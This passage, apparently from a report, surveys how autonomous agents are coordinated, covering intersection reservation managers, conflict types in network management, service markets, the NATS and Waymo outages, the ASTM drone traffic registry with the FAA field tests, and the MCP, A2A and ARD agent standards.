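However, the manager cannot physically stop a car from entering without a grant. Entering without one is against the rules, and the guarantee of a safe crossing covers only cars that follow them. Dresner and Stone concede that no system could stop a suicidal driver from steering into oncoming traffic.

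Ordinary human drivers, a more common kind of non-participant, cannot send requests, so Dresner and Stone kept the traffic lights for them. The manager treats any lane with a green light as if it were full of human-driven cars, and lets self-driving cars through a red light only on tiles that cars from the green lanes could not reach. This is safe but wasteful, so the benefit shrinks as the share of human drivers grows. When human drivers made up 5% of traffic and the green light went to one lane at a time, they waited far longer than the average car, and in light traffic they waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights.

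### Rules for the conversation

The intersection manager doesn't need access to a driver agent's code, so any manufacturer's car can cross if it sends the right messages and obeys the replies. Two older ideas from multi-agent systems research apply the same principle more widely.

An *electronic institution* is a set of rules for how software agents interact in a shared environment. Researchers in Spain developed the idea in the 1990s, with a fish auction as their model. The designer defines roles, such as buyer, seller and auctioneer, and divides the business into scenes, such as admission, bidding and payment. Each scene is a conversation with fixed steps, and the rules list which messages each role may send at each step. For example, a buyer may bid only after the auctioneer has called a price, and may enter the payment scene only after making a winning bid.

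If every message passes through the institution's own software, that software can discard any message sent out of turn, however the agents work internally. But a permitted message can still be a lie or a foolish bid, and the software has no control over what happens elsewhere. For example, two buyers could agree by private message to keep their bids low, and their bids would still follow the institution's rules.

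The *Contract Net*, which Reid Smith published in 1980, is a procedure for handing out work. An agent with a task, called the manager, announces it. Other agents decide whether the task suits them and, if it does, send bids. The manager picks a bid, and the winning agent, called the contractor, does the work and reports back. An agent can be the manager of one task and a contractor on another, so the system needs no permanent arbiter.

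The Contract Net assigns tasks to agents, but it does not check whether two tasks are compatible. In the server example, suppose one manager announced "cut the group to nine servers" and another announced "raise it to thirteen". The procedure could find an excellent contractor for each, and the loop would continue.

### Five types of conflict

The right procedure depends on what the agents are in conflict about. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, sort the possibilities for AI agents that run telecommunications networks. Their document is an Internet-Draft from June 2026, a proposal that engineers circulate for discussion while they develop internet standards. It is a work in progress, reports no experiments, and expires on 12 December 2026. They distinguish five types of conflict:

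- **Hard contradictions.** No plan can satisfy both demands. In their example, one goal keeps the data rate of a mobile cell below 5 Mbps (megabits per second) and another keeps the same cell above 8 Mbps.
- **Soft contradictions.** The demands pull against each other but may be compatible, such as a minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost. Janz and colleagues consider this the most common type in operation.
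- **Action and ordering conflicts.** Two agents act on the same thing, and the result depends on who goes first.
- **Impact-level conflicts.** Two agents act on different things, but the effect of one action undoes the other. One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, for example, and a power-saving feature cancels the gain.
- **Conflicts with a constraint that is nobody's goal.** An agent's plan runs into a setting that an engineer once typed in by hand, say. The agent has no counterpart to bargain with.

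The conflict between the two server agents is a hard contradiction.

Janz and colleagues think another distinction usually matters more for choosing a mechanism. A component can find some conflicts by comparing goals and plans before anyone acts, while others emerge only when the system tries to carry out all the plans together. The clash between 5 and 8 Mbps is of the first kind, but whether a network can deliver a given bandwidth at a given cost often becomes clear only when the system tries to do it.

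Timing alone can produce an emergent conflict. In another of their examples, four programs help enlarge a "slice", a share of a network set aside for one service. The radio program takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second. The program that recalculates routes needs seconds or minutes to adjust, and meanwhile the admission program lets in extra users. Until the routes catch up, the neighbouring slice is too slow for its users. Each program works correctly, and an arbiter that inspected their requests one by one would find no reason to refuse any of them.

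Janz and colleagues recommend catching such cases by rehearsing plans on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network, and checking the real effects afterwards. The intersection manager's tile simulation is a small digital twin. It works well because a car's path over the next few seconds is easy to predict. A twin of a busy network, or of an office full of AI agents, would be much harder to build, and an arbiter that relied on an inaccurate twin would approve plans that clash.

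### From commands to negotiation

Janz and colleagues list ten families of mechanism for resolving conflicts. The four in this table run from more central control to less.

| Mechanism | How it settles a conflict | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct arbitration | A coordinator decides by priority, override or taking turns | Conflicts visible on inspection, where one side has a defensible priority | Copes badly with many agents that want different things |
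| Utility reconciliation | A component scores each joint plan against every goal and picks the highest weighted total | Conflicts of degree | The weights contain value judgements that are easy to overlook |
| Market | Agents bid, and prices determine who gets what | Many agents competing for a scarce resource, with no authority they all trust | Little use when agents disagree about aims instead of resources |
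| Negotiation | Agents exchange offers and concessions | Agents that keep their limits private and have no common currency | The agents may fail to agree |

Only direct arbitration is likely to help the cell with two incompatible data-rate goals. No price or compromise can produce a rate both below 5 Mbps and above 8 Mbps, so the arbiter has to refuse one goal or send it back to its owner.

Because networks have conflicts of every type, Janz and colleagues advise combining mechanisms. A guard first enforces prohibitions by removing the plans that no agent may carry out. An arbiter, market or other mechanism chooses among the remaining plans, and a digital twin tests them before any are carried out. If harm still occurs, the system returns to its last good configuration and alerts a person.

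### When prices can replace a central decider

An arbiter is awkward when the agents belong to different organizations. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a city that detects traffic accidents with its own street cameras and an AI model in a company's cloud. The city is not allowed to release the raw video, and neither side will let the other control its machines. Prices could coordinate the two sides instead, and Lovén and colleagues asked when prices work as well as a central planner with full information.

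Whether a simple rule can find the best allocation depends on how the services share components. The structure is *laminar* if, for any two components, the sets of services that depend on them are either nested or have nothing in common. Tree-shaped dependencies are always laminar. In a laminar structure, the possible allocations form a polymatroid, and accepting the most valuable bids first and skipping any that no longer fit is enough to find the best one.

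The simple rule can fail when the lists cross. Suppose service A needs machine 1, service C needs machine 2, and service B needs both. Each machine can handle one job, and customers value A at 2, B at 3 and C at 2. The list for machine 1 is A and B, and the list for machine 2 is B and C, so the lists cross. The rule accepts B first because it has the highest value. B fills both machines for a total of 3, while A and C together would have been worth 4. If B needed only machine 1, the lists would not cross, and the rule would correctly accept B and C for a total of 5.

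A crossing can also reward lying. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment scheme, each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value everyone else receives. If the market finds the best allocation, A's customer wins by bidding honestly and pays 1, because the others get 2 and would have got 3 without A. Under the simple rule, the customer gets nothing by bidding honestly, but can claim to value A at 4, win, still pay 1, and receive a service worth 2.

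With three customers, a computer could avoid the problem by checking every combination. In large networks with complex dependencies, finding the best allocation is NP-hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz met the same kind of difficulty when searching for social laws.

Suitable prices may exist even where the simple rule fails. If each machine cost 1.8, the customers for A and C would buy and the customer for B, facing a price of 3.6, would not. Lovén and colleagues show that such prices still exist with some kinds of crossing but can fail to exist in more tangled structures. Janz and colleagues, who summarize an earlier version of this work, make a coarser distinction between simple and entangled dependencies. Lauri Lovén is an author of both papers, so they are not independent support for the result.

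In simulations, the simple rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds under heavy load when there was a single crossing, but it never did so in laminar structures. In four of six heavily loaded settings, a market with good theoretical properties did worse than a posted price that rose and fell with demand. The guarantee of honest bidding also covers only one round at a time and assumes, among other things, that an agent's tasks do not share a budget.

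A market is decentralized in the sense that prices remove the need for someone who controls every machine, but it still has a coordination layer, the shared step that collects bids and computes the result.

Where dependencies are entangled, Lovén and colleagues propose putting the entangled components behind a simple interface. A company they call an *integrator* manages those components centrally and offers outsiders a simple product with a stated capacity. In the example with two machines, an integrator could hide both machines and sell one unit of A and one of C. It could deliver everything it sold, and no bids would clash, but nobody could buy B, even a customer who valued it at 10. In the simulations too, the simple interface restored the best allocation among the products on offer but reduced throughput.

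The separation between integrators also has to be complete. If two integrators have a hidden dependency on the same processor, both may promise capacity that only one can deliver.

Agents can sometimes also coordinate without prices. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes cars that arrange their crossings directly with each other. At intersections with low to moderate traffic, this gives them many of the benefits of a manager without roadside equipment. A manager is worth its cost at busy intersections, where its failure would also do the most damage.

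### Outage

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers. According to the final report by NATS, the company that runs the service, the software received the plan at 8:32 a.m. The plan had an unusual combination of features, including two waypoints with identical names. Aviation News reported that it was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The software could not process the route and shut down to avoid sending controllers wrong information.

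NATS had a backup on separate hardware with its own power supply. The backup applied the same logic to the same plan and shut down too. Both were out of action in under 20 seconds. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which two safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

The controllers, who are the arbiters in this system, could still talk to pilots and direct aircraft, but they were losing the information they use to make decisions. A store held four hours of flight plans, but these grew less accurate as flights changed, and staff had to type in new plans by hand. The software could process more than 800 plans an hour at peak, far more than people could enter. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, to 60 from 12:30 and to 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last limits ended at 18:03.

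NATS reports no safety incidents, so in that respect the fallback worked. But the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, estimated that the failure affected about 700,000 passengers, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled.

The usual remedy for an outage is a spare copy, which protects against a broken machine or a power cut but not against an error that both copies share. A backup with separately written logic might have kept working, but it could also have given different results from the original at other times, and someone would have had to decide which to trust.

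A simpler remedy is to set aside the input that causes trouble and carry on with the rest. NATS points out that its software could not just delete a difficult flight plan, because controllers must know about every flight. The software could have passed the plan to a person, but its log recorded only that something had gone wrong, not which plan was responsible. Engineers first called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure. Within 20 minutes of that call, they had isolated the flight plan message and could start to restore the system.

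NATS installed a fix three weeks later. Haigh (2024) told Parliament in *CAA publication of independent report into NATS technical failure* that the independent reviewers thought the same circumstances were unlikely to recur. That is reassuring about this flight plan, but the next unusual input will probably be different.

### Agents that rely too much on the arbiter

An arbiter's failure is worse when the agents have stopped doing their own safety checks. In Dresner and Stone's system, cars ignore their own collision sensors inside the intersection, because the manager routes them so close together that a planned near miss looks like an imminent crash. This saves time as long as everything works, but if a car breaks down and the manager does not react, the others drive into it.

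Dresner and Stone simulated this by suddenly stopping one car in heavy traffic, then counting how many cars, including that one, had crashed a minute later.

| What the manager does | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Refuses all new requests | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also sends an emergency stop that every car receives | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from refusing new requests, which requires nothing new from the cars. The emergency message helps cars whose requests were already granted. Those outside the intersection stop if they can, and those inside go back to relying on their sensors. Making every car brake at once would be more dangerous, because cars that could have driven out of the intersection would become obstacles.

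The message also has to come quickly. When the manager detected the breakdown five seconds late, about as many cars crashed as when it reacted at once but no car received the message. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, also from 2008, Dresner and Stone call their system unsuitable for deployment without these measures. Dealing with delay therefore depends partly on the agents, which need to keep their own means of avoiding a collision and detect when to use it again.

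### Overload

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's self-driving taxis follow the convention of treating a dark signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. A car may also ask for confirmation before it proceeds, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Human staff answer these requests remotely.

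During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and acknowledges that the delays added to congestion. It eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

The account of a March 2026 public hearing by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, is harsher. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car or how long the cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how far demand exceeded capacity.

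Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer 20 questions a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number of questions to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait half an hour. The staff are overwhelmed despite having twice the capacity they normally need, because the power cut makes the cars all need help at once.

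In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, judged this a failure of operational management and apparently not of the cars' software. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the remote staff treat every car as a separate case. The cars all got answers from the remote staff, but they may not have had an arbiter to decide which car should move first.

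One remedy is to limit how often agents can send requests. Dresner and Stone make a refused car wait before it asks again, up to half a second when it is far away and less as it gets closer. The manager then receives fewer requests and spends more of its time on the cars that need an answer soonest. Waymo has also introduced a system that handles the most urgent problems first.

Waymo's other remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively at dark signals. This moves part of the decision back into each car, which should shorten the queue but gives up a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who wants regulators to set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

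Agents also need a harmless way to wait. A car can stop safely at the edge of the road, but stopping in a traffic lane shifts the risk to others.

### One wrong rule for everyone

An arbiter can run without interruption and still do harm, because a mistake in its rule affects every agent. An early version of the intersection manager treated the whole intersection as one tile and did not let cars accelerate inside it. In heavy traffic, a car that had slowed down while waiting had to cross slowly, so the next car waited longer and crossed even more slowly. Eventually the intersection deadlocked, even though none of the cars had a fault.

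Errors of this kind can also look like improvements. With two lanes in each direction, changing the grid from 2 × 2 tiles to 3 × 3 increased delays, because cars travelling in opposite directions now competed for the middle row of tiles even though their paths never met.

Designers can guard against this by testing a new rule in simulation, then introducing it at a few intersections before the rest. A central rule is at least easy to replace. An engineer can change the manager's policy without updating the cars, because driver agents have no information about how the manager decides. A mistake in a rule inside the agents can spread just as widely if they all run the same software, as Waymo's cars do, and the correction then has to reach every agent.

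### Capture

Whoever sets an arbiter's rule also decides which agents wait. One proposed version of the reservation system auctions places in the intersection, which gives some drivers preferential access. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines this as a legal and ethical problem. A city might choose such a system openly, but an arbiter is *captured* when it serves a participant or its own operator at the expense of the agents that depend on it.

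Participants can try to gain an advantage by giving an arbiter false information. Dresner and Stone let ambulances and fire engines mark their requests to cross an intersection as emergencies, and the intersection manager then grants reservations only to vehicles in the same lanes as the emergency vehicles. Any car could send the same mark to get through faster, so they suggest that real emergency vehicles prove their identity with a secret key.

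A dishonest operator is harder to stop. Lovén and colleagues prove that honest bidding is in bidders' interest in their market, but the proof assumes that the operator follows the rules. Janz and colleagues cite later work by Lovén and others on markets that run for many rounds, where the operator may behave strategically too. They report that monitoring does not deter cheating, and that the remedy is to remove the incentive to cheat. The operator can bind itself to rules it cannot secretly change, a separate organization can run the market, or several providers can compete.

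Competition between arbiters suits a market for computing power, where a customer can take a job elsewhere, but it works poorly at an intersection, because if two managers granted the same tiles to different cars, another arbiter would have to resolve the conflict.

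## Registries that record intentions without deciding: the case of drone traffic

Competing drone companies plan flights through the same low airspace, but none has authority over the others, and no controller assigns routes or settles conflicts. They coordinate through a shared registry. Each company records where its drones will be, checks what the others have recorded, and changes its own plans if they clash.

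The rules come from the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21), published in 2021 by the international standards body ASTM. Operators can agree to follow the standard, or a regulator can require it. Each operator works through a *service supplier*, whose software plans flights and exchanges information with other suppliers. Some operators, such as the delivery company Wing, have built their own. The suppliers find each other through a *discovery and synchronization service* ("discovery service"). NASA describes this service as the industry's response to a need that the agency's research on drone traffic first identified.

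### Flights as blocks of space and time

A supplier describes a flight as a chain of blocks of airspace. Each block has limits in latitude, longitude and altitude, a start time (the earliest the drone could enter) and an end time (the latest it could leave). The blocks touch or overlap, so a drone on a delivery passes from one to the next without a gap. For a survey of a field, where the exact path doesn't matter, one block can cover the whole flight.

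Two plans conflict if a block from one shares at least one point in space with a block from the other and their times overlap. A computer can check this quickly without knowing what either drone is doing there. A registry of AI agents would need a comparable test for actions such as editing a file or spending from a budget, but that test is much harder to define.

The supplier has to make each block large enough to allow for the drone's navigation errors, and make it last long enough to allow for uncertain winds and a late departure. A block that is too small gives other operators a false sense of security, while one that is too large keeps them out of airspace that nobody is using. An operator with precise drones can use smaller blocks, which gives it a reason to invest in precision.

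Only the supplier that draws the blocks needs to know how the drone flies. Other suppliers receive the blocks and can check for conflicts without a model of every drone on the market. This suits rival companies, which cannot inspect each other's systems.

### Proof of having looked

Before a flight, the supplier goes through these steps:

1. **Search.** It sends the discovery service the area and times it is interested in. The service returns a list of plans nearby and the supplier responsible for each. It works from a coarse map, so it never misses a real overlap but sometimes lists a plan that is merely close.
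2. **Details.** It asks those suppliers directly for the exact blocks. Each plan comes with a version number, which changes whenever the plan does.
3. **Planning.** It adjusts its own route or timing until there are no forbidden overlaps. ASTM deliberately leaves the method to the supplier.
4. **Filing.** It sends the discovery service an outline of the new plan, together with the version numbers of all the relevant plans. If a number is missing or out of date, the service refuses the entry.
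5. **Notification.** Once the service accepts the entry, it gives the plan a version number of its own and returns a list of suppliers that need to know. The supplier then sends them the details.

The fourth step prevents two suppliers from claiming the same space at once. Suppose supplier A plans a pharmacy delivery and supplier B a meal delivery, and both routes cross the same block of air above a park. A wants the block from 12:10 to 12:12, and B wants it from 12:11 to 12:13.

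| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A searches the area and finds no plans. |
| 12:00:01 | B searches the area and finds no plans either. |
| 12:00:03 | A files its plan with an empty list of version numbers. The service accepts it and gives it the number 701. |
| 12:00:04 | B files its plan, also with an empty list. The service refuses because 701 is missing, and points B to A's plan. |
| 12:00:05 | B gets the details from A and finds that the plans overlap from 12:11 to 12:12. |
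| 12:00:08 | B files again for 12:12:30 to 12:14:30 and includes 701. The service accepts. |

Both suppliers searched before either had filed a plan, so each correctly found none. Without the check, both would then have filed, and both drones could have been above the park at 12:11. The check rejects whichever entry reaches the service second, because it lacks the version number of the first, and its supplier has to search again. The check also catches late changes. If, at 12:00:06, A had extended its slot to 12:13, its version number would have changed and B's second attempt would have failed too.

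Database engineers call this approach optimistic concurrency control. Participants can work without locking each other out, and the system rejects any update based on an old copy of the data. InterUSS, an open-source project that maintains an implementation of the discovery service, has automated tests to check that the service rejects an entry with a missing number and lists the conflicting plans in its reply.

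However, the version number is only evidence that B has seen A's plan. The discovery service does not check that B has avoided it, and could not do so reliably, because it may hold only a rough outline of each flight. If a software fault had made B file its original slot with the number 701, the service would have accepted the entry. The service can turn away a supplier with outdated information, but it is still a registry, because it never chooses between two plans and relies on suppliers to use the information properly.

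### Who gives way

As with the two server agents, the registry alone does not determine who gives way, so drone traffic also follows a convention. Regulators can define levels of priority, and a supplier has to plan a lower-priority flight around any higher-priority one. Regulators also decide whether flights of equal priority may overlap. For example, they might allow hobbyists' flights to overlap if the pilots can see each other's drones. If overlap is not allowed, the flight planned first has priority.

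B had to wait because A filed one second earlier. If B had found no free route, it could not have filed an acceptable plan, and its drone would have had to stay on the ground. If a conflict arises in the air and no route is free, the drones need some other form of avoidance or arbitration, which the ASTM standard does not cover.

First come, first served is simple and does not require anyone to judge whose flight matters more, but it favours operators that can plan early. A survey company may know on Monday that it wants the air above a park at noon on Friday, whereas a restaurant learns of a lunch order only minutes before the flight. The standard sets no price on reservations, so operators may also be tempted to reserve more than they need. ASTM intends blocks to be no larger than safety requires, but F3548-21 contains no fairness requirements and only makes suppliers keep logs that could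 inform them later.

One possible improvement is to let suppliers negotiate. In Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, the co-chair of the ASTM working group says negotiation over access to airspace would help fairness, and describes it as something for later versions of the standard. B might then ask A to leave two minutes later, perhaps in return for a favour another day. Regulators may have to settle the larger questions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's presentation *Operator Consortium Discussion* lists equitable access, priority among flights and ownership of the discovery service as policy topics. Ownership matters because a registry's owner can exclude a competitor by refusing its entries, even if the registry only records intentions.

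### When a flight departs from its plan

Suppose that at 12:11:30 supplier A's drone develops a fault and drifts off its route. Supplier A marks the flight as *nonconforming* and adds blocks covering wherever the drone might go, such as the air above the park until 12:15. This time the discovery service does not require version numbers, because the entry describes where the drone is likely to be, whether or not that space is free.

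B's flight, due at 12:12:30, now overlaps with the new blocks. B's supplier receives a notification and can ask for the stray drone's position, if available. B's operator then decides whether to delay the flight, replan it or avoid the other drone in the air. If A's drone gets back inside an agreed plan, its flight returns to normal. If it stays outside for too long, the flight becomes *contingent*, a status from which it can only end. A supplier also treats a drone as nonconforming if its position reports stop for too long.

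This reverses the usual order of priority, because a drone that kept to its plan has to make way for one that broke its plan. That is safer, but it lets careless operators disrupt the flights of careful ones. ASTM's answer is a service that tracks how often each operator's drones leave their plans and notifies the operator when its record is inadequate. The service imposes no penalty, so a regulator would have to add one if operators ignored the notifications.

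The standard deals with wind mostly in advance, through the size and timing of the blocks. If the wind is stronger than the supplier allowed for, the flight becomes nonconforming. A regulator can assign a higher priority to urgent flights, such as a police drone heading to an accident, and other operators have to plan around them.

An authorized body can also publish a *constraint*, a block of space and time with information about the airspace, such as a closure around a fire or the planned route of a helicopter. A supplier only has to make its users aware of the constraint, and the drone's operator is responsible for complying. In the terms used earlier, a constraint that closes airspace is a stated rule unless something else enforces it.

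The discovery service can fail, so a region can run several synchronized copies that suppliers can switch between. Copies that run the same software can still fail from a common cause, as the British flight-plan system and its backup did. If a supplier fails, its customers cannot activate new flights. ASTM calls this design *fail-safe* because the failure causes a loss of service but not an unsafe condition. Drones already in the air can still follow their agreed plans, although they lose a source of warnings about other drones.

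A supplier's failure also prevents its competitors from getting the details of its plans. The rules for data exchange therefore let an authorized party declare a supplier "down", which restricts what that supplier can file. So even this registry depends on someone's judgement when a participant stops responding.

### The FAA's field test

Between July 2022 and April 2023, the FAA tested the standard with NASA and six service suppliers at sites in New York, Virginia and Texas. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) describes a mix of real and simulated flights, scripted as little as possible so that operators had to react to events. In the final week at each site, they carried out 197 operations in New York and 147 in Virginia and Texas.

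Most flights got a place on the first attempt. Every supplier averaged one attempt except one, which averaged two, and the worst case took six. The FAA credits operators' ability to see all the existing plans before choosing a route. But the airspace was not very crowded. The busiest of the New York areas, which covered 15 square miles, had 18 operations at once. In Virginia and Texas, the densest moment had six drones within a fifth of a square mile. The result is encouraging for light traffic but less informative about a city full of delivery drones.

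Higher-priority flights tested the system harder because they forced other operators to change plans they had already agreed. In New York, operators filed 101 such flights, which affected 98 others. The affected operators took 74 seconds on average to replan, and in one case almost seven minutes. In Virginia and Texas, the seven replans took 162 seconds on average and up to 12 minutes, partly because some software required the drone to land first. The FAA warns against treating the replanning times from New York as typical, since they reflect problems with data collection and the pace of human planners.

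Even so, they suggest that a registry can help clear the way for an ambulance drone that is still some minutes away, but cannot prevent a collision ten seconds away. If replanning takes 74 seconds, a drone flying at 20 m/s covers about 1.5 km in that time.

The FAA also counted how many operations left their plans and measured how long suppliers took to warn each other. Some of these departures were planned as part of the test.

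| | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 105 | 255 |
| Left their plans deliberately | 36 | 16 |
| Left their plans unexpectedly | 5 | 34 |
| Average delay before other suppliers received a warning | 1.1 s | 2.1 s |
| Delay within which 95% of warnings arrived | 4.5 s | 7.3 s |
| Longest delay | 272 s | 84 s |

The standard calls for notification within five seconds, which New York met for 95% of warnings and the other sites did not. The FAA thinks data-collection problems or network delays could explain the outliers. The 34 unexpected departures in Virginia and Texas, about 13% of operations, were usually due to drones that strayed by accident, flights that overran their time, or failures in suppliers' software. The software failures are worrying because the same software is supposed to warn others about problems.

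Several parts of the design were still incomplete. The implementation gaps listed by the FAA include tracking operators' long-term records and declaring a supplier down. The automated tests that suppliers had to pass covered only some of the standard's requirements. Participants also found that the standard needed clearer guidance for cases where a high-priority flight meets a low-priority drone that is already off its plan and each has a claim to the space.

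The FAA concludes that the standard should help keep drones flown by different operators apart, but that it needs to be evaluated in real operations. The test could not measure how many collisions the registry prevents, because it included no comparison with uncoordinated traffic. It also did not cover dishonest participants. The researchers considered having one participant send bad data to see whether suppliers would accept improperly secured messages, but left this out of the final test.

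### How much planning can achieve

ASTM estimates that planning ahead makes mid-air collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The reduction depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their plans.

A rough calculation shows how much the benefit of planning depends on drones following filed plans. Suppose planning prevents every collision between two drones that follow their plans, but no others. Let f be the chance that a given drone is off its plan, or never filed one, at the moment of an encounter. If the two drones are independent, the share of encounters with at least one such drone is 1 − (1 − f)². For f = 5%, this is almost 10%, so planning makes collisions only about ten times less likely. A hundredfold reduction requires f to be about 0.5%.

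The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a warning gives other operators a chance to move away from a stray drone. We also can't use the FAA's 13% as a value for f, since it counts flights that left their plans at any point, even briefly. Still, a small minority of drones outside the system can account for most of the remaining risk. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, a study in NASA's archive, also links the value of planning to the likelihood of such flights. It examines situations where planning cannot ensure safety without monitoring, and possibly other ways of keeping drones apart.

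### Commercial use in North Texas

In July 2024, the FAA announced that Wing and Zipline, two competing delivery companies, could fly in the same airspace around Dallas without observers on the ground. They keep their drones apart by sharing flight plans through such systems. Compared with the field test, this is better evidence that rivals can run a common registry from day to day, with real customers and no central controller. It is weaker evidence about dense traffic. Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS focus group turns its attention to DSS performance and scalability* describes ongoing work to speed up the discovery service and test it under heavier loads.

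Operators are also adding rules about who gives way. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, describes common rules that the company had to adopt by 6 March 2026. The rules divide flights into low and high priority. A high-priority flight may conflict with low-priority ones, including those already in progress.

An operator that wants to use the high priority level has to justify this to a committee. This is sensible, because otherwise any operator could label a routine delivery urgent, just as any car at Dresner and Stone's intersection could claim to be an ambulance. The registry still has no arbiter to settle individual conflicts during flights, but the committee makes some of an arbiter's decisions in advance by deciding who may use the level that takes precedence.

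### Planning ahead or avoiding in flight

Under F3548-21, planning protects two drones from each other only if both file plans. The standard covers a crewed aircraft only when someone has published a constraint around its flight, but helicopters and small planes can fly low, sometimes at short notice. Planning is one of three layers that aviation uses to separate aircraft. Aircraft that planning does not cover depend on the other two, separation during flight and last-moment collision avoidance.

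This is now contested in the US. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and Part 146, which would regulate companies that provide planning and similar services. Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office, which had received the rule in July, was still reviewing it.

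The proposal would change the right-of-way rules so that, in some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone. There are exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for the controlled airspace around major airports, and for flights over the most densely populated areas.

The case for the change is that a drone can avoid an aircraft much more easily if the aircraft broadcasts its position. A small radio receiver can pick up the broadcast from far away, whereas detecting a silent aircraft requires cameras, radar or other sensors, which add weight and cost. The rule would also give pilots a reason to install a transmitter. If they all did, drones could avoid crewed aircraft in flight without anyone having to file a plan.

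The argument against the proposal is that a pilot may be unable to yield. If a helicopter flying at 50 m/s meets a drone flying towards it at 20 m/s, and the pilot first notices the drone from 350 m away, they are five seconds apart. From further away, the pilot may not see the drone at all, and has no access to its plan unless the helicopter carries equipment for this. A right-of-way convention works only if the agent that has to give way can detect the other in time. The proposal puts that duty on the pilot when the drone has trouble detecting the aircraft, so there is a risk that neither will act.

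The objection seems strong while many aircraft have no transmitter, and it weakens as more install one. Better planning would only partly help. Someone could publish a constraint around each helicopter flight, but an air ambulance may take off before drone operators can replan. In-flight avoidance can cope with short notice and with aircraft that filed nothing, provided the drone can detect them. The FAA treats in-flight avoidance as a separate service with its own evidence. Its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, a form for assessing service suppliers, calls for simulations or flight tests of systems that detect and avoid other aircraft.

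Avoiding other aircraft in flight can also disrupt the planning. A drone that swerves around a helicopter may leave its own blocks and enter another drone's. ASTM anticipates this. If the drone cannot fit the manoeuvre into its plan or find a new conflict-free plan, it may have to become contingent and end its flight. In busy airspace, one swerve could force several other drones to replan.

In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comment on the right-of-way change and on the devices that aircraft use to broadcast their position. Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones will communicate and avoid collisions. A registry of drone flights cannot fill these gaps unless crewed aircraft also join it.

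## What AI agent standards coordinate and what they leave to the agents

AI agents now have shared standards for finding each other, handing over work and using tools. But none of the main standards includes a test for conflicts comparable to the simple one for drones, where two flights conflict only if they need the same airspace at the same time. Two agents can therefore follow every rule in these standards and still undo each other's work.

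### What each standard does

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools. A company that wants agents to use its software runs an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools such as "resize a group of machines" or "search the customer database". An agent picks a tool and sends a request, and the server does the work and returns the result.

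A revision dated 28 July 2026 made MCP *stateless*. On the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers call it the largest revision since launch. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, every request now carries the protocol version and a list of what the client can handle, so the client and server no longer need an opening handshake. If a server needs to link several requests, it issues a label that the client sends back each time. A company whose MCP server gets many requests can now run many copies of it and send requests to each copy in turn.

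*Agent2Agent* (A2A), which came from Google, lets one agent hand work to another. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now oversees it, describes four kinds of object in the standard:

- An *agent card* describes an agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A *task* is a unit of work with its own ID and a state, such as "working" or "completed".
- A *message* carries text, files or data between the two agents.
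- An *artifact* is what the task produces, such as a report.

One design principle of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is that agents stay opaque, meaning they work together without sharing their plans, memory or tools. This lets rival companies' agents cooperate without exposing trade secrets, but it also hides the plans that agents would have to compare to find conflicts.

*Agentic Resource Discovery* (ARD) is newer, and its August 2026 version is still a proposal. Bu, Guha and Smith explain in *ARD Specification* (2026) that users and developers currently have to install or hardcode each agent before using it. Most language models choose among tools by reading every description at once, which becomes impractical with thousands of tools. Under ARD, owners of agents and tools publish descriptions on their own websites, and a separate search service indexes them as a search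 engine indexes web pages.

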